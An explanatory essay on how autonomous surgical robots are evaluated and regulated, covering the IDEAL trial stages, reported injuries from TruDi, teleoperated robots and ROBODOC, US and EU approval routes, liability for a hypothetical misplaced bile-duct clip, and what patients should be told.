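Drugs are usually tested as fixed products in blinded randomised trials, but this method suits surgery poorly. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* gives three reasons: results depend on the surgeon's skill, developers keep changing the device and technique, and surgeons and patients often have strong preferences that make random assignment difficult. Surgical researchers therefore proposed the IDEAL framework in 2009, named after its stages (idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study). Later versions add a preclinical stage 0.

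The purposes below follow *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery* and, for stage 0, *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems*. The last column applies them to a hypothetical robot that clips the cystic duct.

| Stage | Purpose | Possible test of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0, preclinical | Check safety and feasibility before treating patients | Simulation, ex vivo tissue and live animals |
| 1, idea | Prove the concept in fewer than ten highly selected patients | A surgeon approves every clip in patients with clear anatomy |
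| 2a, development | Refine the technique in a few selected patients | The team reports every software change and every takeover |
| 2b, exploration | Study how people learn to use it | Several hospitals measure how well new supervisors catch errors |
| 3, assessment | Compare it with current treatment | A randomised trial against clipping by a surgeon |
| 4, long-term study | Watch for rare or late harm | A registry counts bile duct injuries |

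SRT-H, STAR and the rabbit robot are at stage 0. Many established surgical robots have not completed every stage either. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that most had evidence only from stages 0 to 2b, and that only Intuitive's had completed every stage, after more than twenty years on the market.

Learned software is harder to assign to a stage, because a model may have trained on millions of past images without ever having affected a patient. *From scanner to scalpel* therefore argues that the number of patients in the data shouldn't determine a system's stage. It also considers whether the evaluation used old records, ran silently during live procedures or influenced care. A clipping robot could also be tested silently. Its policy would compute movements while a surgeon operated as usual, and researchers would look for moments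 when it would have clipped the wrong structure. This would not be a closed-loop test, because the robot would not carry out those movements.

Guzman and colleagues recommend using IDEAL for digital surgery and propose multi-phase clinical trials for the riskiest systems. Their table lists the minimum number of procedures only as "X". The right number depends on how much harm regulators and patients are willing to risk. To exclude a bile duct injury rate above 0.3%, they would need at least 1,000 procedures, far more than IDEAL stages 1 and 2a would provide.

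## What harm has been reported, and who answers for it?

Even a trial of 1,000 patients can miss a rare injury, so regulators also collect reports of harm after a device reaches the market. Those reports describe many injuries involving surgical robots and AI, but in most cases a surgeon was moving the instruments:

| Device | Who moved the instruments? | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery | The surgeon, while software showed the instrument's position | At least 10 injuries from late 2021 to November 2025 |
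| Robots controlled from a console | The surgeon, by teleoperation | 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths in US reports, 2000–2013 |
| A robot that helps to place spinal screws | The surgeon, with the robot's help | A misplaced screw, in a lawsuit decided in part in July 2026 |
| ROBODOC, a bone-milling robot | The robot, following the surgeon's plan | About 200 cases pending in 2007 |

Only ROBODOC acted autonomously, and it followed a fixed plan. Hospitals don't yet use learned policies for soft-tissue surgery, so the lack of reported injuries from them is no evidence that they are safe.

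### The TruDi reports

TruDi tracks an instrument inside the patient's head and shows its position on a scan. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning software that identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. The software only advises the surgeon and can't move instruments.

Reuters counted the reports that the FDA received before and after this change, in an investigation that Tuoi Tre News republished as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years without AI, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had given surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One patient leaked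 fluid from around the brain, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two others had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. The same surgeon had operated on both, and Acclarent had paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024. One suit alleges that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that no credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to any alleged injury. Reuters could not verify the suits' claims.

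TruDi had roughly nine times as many reports per year with AI as without it. But nobody has published the number of operations in each period, and if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation didn't change. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to report, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. The FDA's *Class 1 Recall* (2017) notice described accuracy errors in surgical navigation systems years before TruDi had AI.

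Two recalls confirm that TruDi could be inaccurate in certain setups. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), the screen could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The agency attributed the error to a software design change, and the recall covered 141 units. RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) lists a second recall, of 1,198 instrument adapters that might make the system less accurate than specified when used with certain patient trackers. Neither record mentions AI. The recalls don't explain the strokes, because both patients had balloon procedures before the first recall, which concerned only the curette.

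Evidence about the software has been hard to get. Manatt's *AI Litigation Update* describes a patient who asked a Texas court in August 2023 to order Acclarent to provide information before she sued. An appeals court ruled that the company did not have to send a representative for questioning at that stage, Law360's *Texas Court* (2024) reports. In February 2026, a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgery to resolve a dispute about evidence, according to Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026).

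### Fourteen years of reports on teleoperated robots

Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots from the FDA's public database. Software extracted details from the written descriptions, and the researchers checked the results by hand. About three-quarters of the reports concerned malfunctions. Broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into patients in 1,557 cases. Another 1,111 cases involved electrical sparking or damaged insulating covers, with 193 injuries. In about 1,000 cases, instruments moved or switched on or off unintentionally, with injuries in 52 cases and deaths in two.

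The overall rate of reports rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 operations in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, but reports of injury or death stayed near 83 per 100,000 from 2007 onwards. The database can't show whether the robots malfunctioned more often or manufacturers, who filed nearly all the reports, became more thorough.

The figure of 83 isn't a true injury rate either. Alemzadeh and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because many events go unreported, but some of these patients would have come to harm in any operation. Deaths per operation were about nine times as common in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery, but the first group of operations is also more dangerous. A device report can show engineers a kind of failure to look for. Researchers also need to know how many operations took place and how many injuries went unreported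 to establish a rate, and they need the device's logs, the video and a comparison with similar operations to establish a cause.

Autonomy would make the reports harder to interpret. A teleoperated instrument that moves while the surgeon's hand is still has malfunctioned, but a learned policy can move an instrument towards the wrong duct even when every motor and sensor is working as designed. A useful report would therefore state whether the surgeon or the software was in control, which software version was running, and what the surgeon had approved.

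### ROBODOC

ROBODOC was the first robot on the market for hip operations, and its makers adapted it from an industrial robot arm. Caetano da Rosa (2007) describes the procedure in *Robodoc*. The surgeon used a computer model of the patient's thigh bone to choose an implant and plan its position. During the operation, the surgeon exposed the hip by hand, and the robot then milled a cavity for the implant in about 20 minutes. The surgeon watched on a monitor and could interrupt the robot, which makes ROBODOC an early case of supervised autonomy.

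Between 1994 and 2004, about 10,000 people in Germany had a ROBODOC operation, almost half of them at one clinic in Frankfurt. The clinic's website told patients there were no complications specific to the robot. Some patients later reported chronic pain, muscle damage and a permanent limp. An orthopaedic surgeon who reoperated on several of them said the robot's milling had destroyed a lot of soft tissue. In 2004, an expert body of the German health insurers reviewed 60 publications and concluded that the method was experimental at best. It found no proof that the robot was better than surgery by hand, and it found a tendency towards more complications, including nerve damage and dislocation. German hospitals had stopped using ROBODOC by then.

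About 200 legal cases were pending in 2007. Caetano da Rosa reports that some clinics had settled with patients, but no court had found a clinic liable. The number of cases doesn't give an injury rate, and some of the injuries also occur in conventional hip replacement.

In the ROBODOC case that reached Germany's highest civil court, the implant fitted exactly, but the patient was left with a damaged nerve. The robot needed a larger opening than a surgeon operating by hand, and it couldn't change its path when soft tissue was in the way. Imprecision was not the main problem, so a surgeon who checked only that the robot followed its plan would have missed harm caused by the plan itself.

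### Approval in the United States

The FDA has no separate approval route for autonomous robots. The route depends on what a device is for, how risky it is and whether a similar device is already on the market:

| Route | Suitable devices | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already on the market | Substantial equivalence, often from laboratory tests alone |
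| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low to moderate risk | That general rules and special controls can keep the device reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The riskiest devices | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical trials |

TruDi took the first route. According to a clearance summary republished by Innolitics, no clinical data was necessary. In laboratory tests, the system's average error in locating an instrument was 0.55 mm. Such tests can show that the tracking works under controlled conditions, but not how often surgeons would notice a wrong position during an operation. ROBODOC eventually took the same route, and the FDA cleared a version for hip replacement in 2008. Its descendant, TSolution One, is one of the three robots that Lee and colleagues placed at level 3.

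A robot's level of autonomy therefore doesn't determine what evidence its maker needs. A new bone-milling robot at level 3 could cite an older one as its equivalent. A robot that learned to clip bile ducts probably couldn't cite the da Vinci, even if its arms were identical, because software that decides where to put a clip raises new safety questions. It would probably need De Novo classification or premarket approval. Because a misplaced clip can do serious harm, the maker would also need the FDA's permission before testing the robot on patients.

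A convincing application to the FDA would include closed-loop tests on varied anatomy, operations on live animals, and a trial in patients that records every time a surgeon corrects the robot or takes over. No statute sets the number of patients for such a trial. If the maker's safety case relies on a surgeon to catch errors, the application should also show how many deliberately planted errors ordinary surgeons catch in time. The FDA's September 2026 guidance on surgical robots is still a draft, and even final guidance doesn't bind manufacturers.

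Software that changes after approval is another difficulty. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (Granados and colleagues, 2026) calls for new regulation of adaptive AI. Epocrates' *AI surgical robots are coming, but regulation isn't ready* (2026) summarises the paper's argument that regulators authorise a device in its current form, but software that keeps learning poses a different risk. American law has partly addressed this since December 2022 by letting the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. The maker doesn't need a new application for changes that follow the plan.

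For a clipping robot, the plan might allow retraining on videos from more hospitals if the new policy makes no more errors than the old one on a fixed set of tests. Adding the ability to cut the duct would need a new application because it changes what the robot is for. The plan also has to specify tests that detect real danger. In the rabbit study, a policy's error on recordings did not reliably predict how safely it behaved, so a plan that relied on that measure could allow a less safe policy.

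The agency has also lost some of the people who could judge such plans. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left during the early 2025 cuts, and that two former employees said some reviewers' workload had nearly doubled. The FDA's parent department says it applies the same rigorous standards as before.

### Approval in the European Union

In the EU, a private organisation called a notified body checks all but the lowest-risk devices before the maker can put a CE mark on them and sell them. The rules have become much stricter since ROBODOC, which Caetano da Rosa says needed no clinical trials to enter the German market. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires clinical evidence and continued monitoring after sale. It puts treatment devices in the highest risk class if they also have a diagnostic function that largely determines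 the treatment, as closed-loop systems do. A robot that identifies a duct and then clips it would arguably belong in this class, and its maker would normally have to run a clinical investigation.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device, as it would for a surgical robot. The Act also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

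The duty doesn't yet apply to surgical robots. It was due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone this to 2 August 2028. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through medical device law, so the duty may apply to surgical robots in a different form.

The word "effectively" makes Article 14 demanding. A stop button gives little protection if the robot closes a clip faster than a person can react, so providing one would satisfy only a superficial reading. A maker that took the duty seriously would test whether surgeons can use the button in time, or build in a pause before each irreversible action. It would also have to define a safe state for each task.

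### A clip on the wrong duct

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to clip the cystic duct. The surgeon confirms the critical view of safety and starts the task. The robot veers towards the main bile duct and closes a clip on it 1.5 seconds later. The surgeon doesn't stop it, and nobody notices the clip before the operation ends. Three days later the patient's skin turns yellow, and she needs major surgery to repair the duct.

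In the United States, the patient could sue the **surgeon** for malpractice. She would have to show that the surgeon fell below the standard expected of a competent colleague, and that this caused her injury. There are at least three possible failures:

1. The surgeon wrongly confirmed the critical view.
2. The surgeon didn't stop the robot.
3. The surgeon didn't check the clip afterwards.

The second accusation is the most obvious but may be the weakest. Even a competent surgeon may need more than 1.5 seconds to recognise the mistake and react. If a competent surgeon couldn't have stopped the clip in time, this surgeon's failure to stop it didn't cause the injury. But the surgeon had several minutes to check the clip and could perhaps have removed it before it did lasting damage.

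The **hospital** usually answers for surgeons it employs. It can also be liable for its own negligence, for example, if it let someone supervise the robot without training or failed to install a safety update. In 2017, Washington State's highest court ruled in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* that the da Vinci's maker had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot as well as the surgeon who used it. Hospitals need such warnings because they decide who is qualified to operate.

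The patient could sue the **manufacturer** for a design defect, a manufacturing defect or a failure to warn. The law on manufacturing defects fits a learned policy poorly because every copy of the software may be identical and work as intended. A design claim fits better. The patient might argue that a safer design was feasible, such as one that pauses for the surgeon to confirm the duct before closing the clip.

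Hudson (2026), who writes for a blog that usually sides with manufacturers, describes *Nalder v. Walsh*, a Mississippi suit over a robot that helps surgeons place screws in the spine. The surgeon told the patient that the robot had "reprogrammed" itself onto the wrong vertebra. The patient sued the surgeon for malpractice and also sued the manufacturer. In July 2026 the judge let the design and manufacturing claims proceed, citing the surgeon's account and a letter in which the FDA accused the manufacturer of not reporting five similar events. The judge dismissed the failure-to-warn claim because the patient hadn't said what warning was missing or whether it would have changed the surgeon's mind. The surviving claims depend partly on the word of a surgeon who has a reason to blame the robot, and Hudson thinks they may still fail for lack of evidence.

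Whether a patient can sue the manufacturer may depend on how the device reached the market. The US Supreme Court has held that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law, because a state court would otherwise be imposing requirements beyond the FDA's. Makers of devices cleared through the 510(k) route generally don't have this protection. *Illinois Federal Judge Finds Claims Against Spinal Implant Maker Preempted* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a judge in Illinois dismissed claims against a spinal implant's makers because of premarket approval, but *Defective Spinal Cord Device Case Survives Motion To Dismiss* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a judge in Maryland rejected the same defence for a spinal cord stimulator. If a clipping robot went through premarket approval, its maker would have done more testing but might be harder to sue, and patients would have more reason to sue the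 surgeon.

### The same clip under EU law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the new rules make this easier in three ways:

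- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

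The first rule would have helped the Texas patient who tried to question Acclarent before suing, but only after she had brought a claim. Once the AI Act's oversight duty (Article 14) applies, a patient could use the second rule to argue that a robot too fast for its supervisor to stop breaches that duty and is therefore presumed defective. No court has yet decided such a case.

Under the older rules, patients could easily lose on causation. FGvW, a German law firm, describes a claim over a broken ceramic part in an artificial hip. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for the manufacturer because a possible defect across the whole series hadn't caused the patient's injury.

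The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can shift blame to the surgeon. If a patient's losses are €1 million and a court considers the robot's defect and the surgeon's carelessness equally to blame, the manufacturer still owes the patient the full €1 million. It can then try to recover a share from the surgeon or hospital. In many American states, the manufacturer would owe only half, and the patient would have to collect the rest from the surgeon.

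The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it. This defence would be hard to use for a clip on the wrong duct, because developers of these robots already know about that mistake and test for it.

The directive doesn't cover carelessness by the surgeon or hospital, which national law governs. German law, for example, presumes that the provider made an error if the harm came from a risk the provider could fully control, such as badly maintained equipment. It is unclear whether a learned policy counts as such a risk, since the hospital can maintain the robot but can't inspect how the policy controls it. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

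### Could the annotators or demonstrators be liable?

A patient might trace the misplaced clip to the training data. Annotators might have marked the main duct as the cystic duct in some videos, or a demonstrator might have habitually placed clips too close to the main duct. A claim against these people would probably fail because they never treated the patient, and because the manufacturer chose the data, trained the policy and decided it was safe to sell. If the annotators or demonstrator were the manufacturer's employees, the company would normally be liable for their mistakes anyway.

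Causation is also hard to prove against an annotator, because when several annotators vote on each frame, one person's mistake often doesn't change the label. A demonstrator may be easier to connect to a robot's behaviour. One research assistant gave most of the released SRT-H demonstrations, so an odd habit in that robot's clipping could well come from them. But a manufacturer that relied on one person without checking their technique would be the more obvious defendant.

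The liability of a company that sells labelled data is less certain. American courts usually don't treat information as a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected claims from two people who picked and ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopaedia. But the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A dataset that marks where it is safe to cut resembles a chart in some ways, although a surgeon never reads it directly. The EU directive makes suppliers of defective components liable, including intangible ones, but it doesn't treat mere information as a product. Lawyers could argue about whether a set of labels is a component or mere information.

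The case for liability would be clearest for deliberate or reckless falsification, such as a contractor inventing labels and certifying them as a surgeon's work. Holding annotators liable for honest disagreement would be unfair and probably harmful. Qualified surgeons often disagree about the critical view, and if each vote could lead to a lawsuit, annotators might mark every unclear frame as unsafe or refuse to label difficult operations.

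### Is the supervising surgeon a scapegoat?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A surgeon who supervises a robot could end up in this position, because the surgeon is in the room, has a licence and insurance, and has a stop button. But almost all the surgeons who watched plain video of bowel operations missed the ureter injuries as they happened. Few surgeons could meet a rule that held the supervisor responsible for every missed error.

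Holding the surgeon liable could also make robots more dangerous. If the surgeon's insurer pays for injuries caused by misplaced clips, the manufacturer has less financial reason to slow the robot down or add a pause.

Defenders of a clear duty reply that someone must remain in charge. Granados and colleagues warn that AI advice could dilute the surgeon's authority and confuse the team about who is in charge. One of them, the urologist Prokar Dasgupta, says that surgeons "must continue to be the chief decision-makers". A surgeon who expects to answer for the result may also prepare better, refuse to use the robot when the anatomy is unclear, and watch more closely. If only the manufacturer were liable, a tired surgeon might let the robot continue when it should be stopped.

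This reply is convincing for decisions the surgeon has time to make. It is much weaker for split-second interventions, because the threat of a lawsuit doesn't shorten reaction time or make similar ducts easier to tell apart. None of the experiments on missed errors tested whether legal responsibility makes supervisors more attentive. Some radiologists and surgeons accepted wrong advice even though they knew researchers were recording their answers, which is a reason to doubt that accountability alone would solve the problem.

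A fairer rule would make the surgeon responsible for choosing a suitable patient, confirming the anatomy, staying ready to intervene and checking the result. The manufacturer would be responsible for errors that a competent, attentive surgeon couldn't have caught in time. To apply the rule, a court would need synchronised video and a log showing what the robot displayed, when it moved and what the surgeon did. The manufacturer shouldn't be the only party with access to that log.

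Professional bodies emphasize different parties' responsibility. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American medical licensing authorities, holds that a physician who chooses to use AI is responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The American Medical Association says that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and must accept it. It adds that anyone who requires doctors to use an AI system should bear the liability if the requirement prevents doctors from reducing the risk. The two positions are compatible if the surgeon had a real choice and enough time to respond, but they conflict when a hospital expects surgeons to use a robot that nobody can stop in time.

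### What should patients be told?

A patient who agrees to "robotic surgery" will probably assume that a surgeon controls the robot, and with nearly all of today's machines that is correct. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, a personal view published by the American College of Surgeons, the surgeon Jacobs (2026) argues that patients must understand who or what is performing the operation and who is accountable if it goes wrong. Jacobs also writes that robots have already removed gallbladders autonomously and that robot-assisted surgery has reached level 4. Both statements would give a patient an inaccurate picture, because SRT-H only clipped and cut, on organs from dead pigs, and none of the FDA-cleared robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed was at level 4.

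To be honest with the first patients whose ducts a robot clips, a surgeon might say, "The robot will place the clips by itself while I watch. I can stop it, but perhaps not in time to prevent every mistake. It has done this in nine other patients, and before that in pigs. It may have risks we don't know about yet. I can place the clips myself if you prefer." The surgeon should also say how many of these operations they have supervised, who would take over in an emergency, and whether they receive money from the manufacturer. Permission to use the recording for training should be a separate question, so that a patient can refuse it and still have the operation.

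German law already requires part of this explanation. In the ROBODOC case (*VI ZR 323/04*, 2006), the Bundesgerichtshof held that doctors may use a new method only after making it unmistakably clear to the patient that the method may carry unknown risks. The patient must be able to weigh those risks against the known risks of the conventional operation. The doctors in this case had told their patient that the method was new, but not that it might have unknown risks, so the court found their explanation inadequate.

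She still lost. The doctors had warned her about nerve damage, the injury she suffered, when they explained the conventional operation. The court reasoned that she had accepted this risk, so the missing warning about unknown risks made no difference to her claim. The same reasoning could defeat a consent claim over an autonomous robot, because surgeons routinely warn gallbladder patients about bile duct injury. A patient who heard that warning, but never learned that a robot would choose where to put the clip, might have to prove malpractice or a defective product instead.
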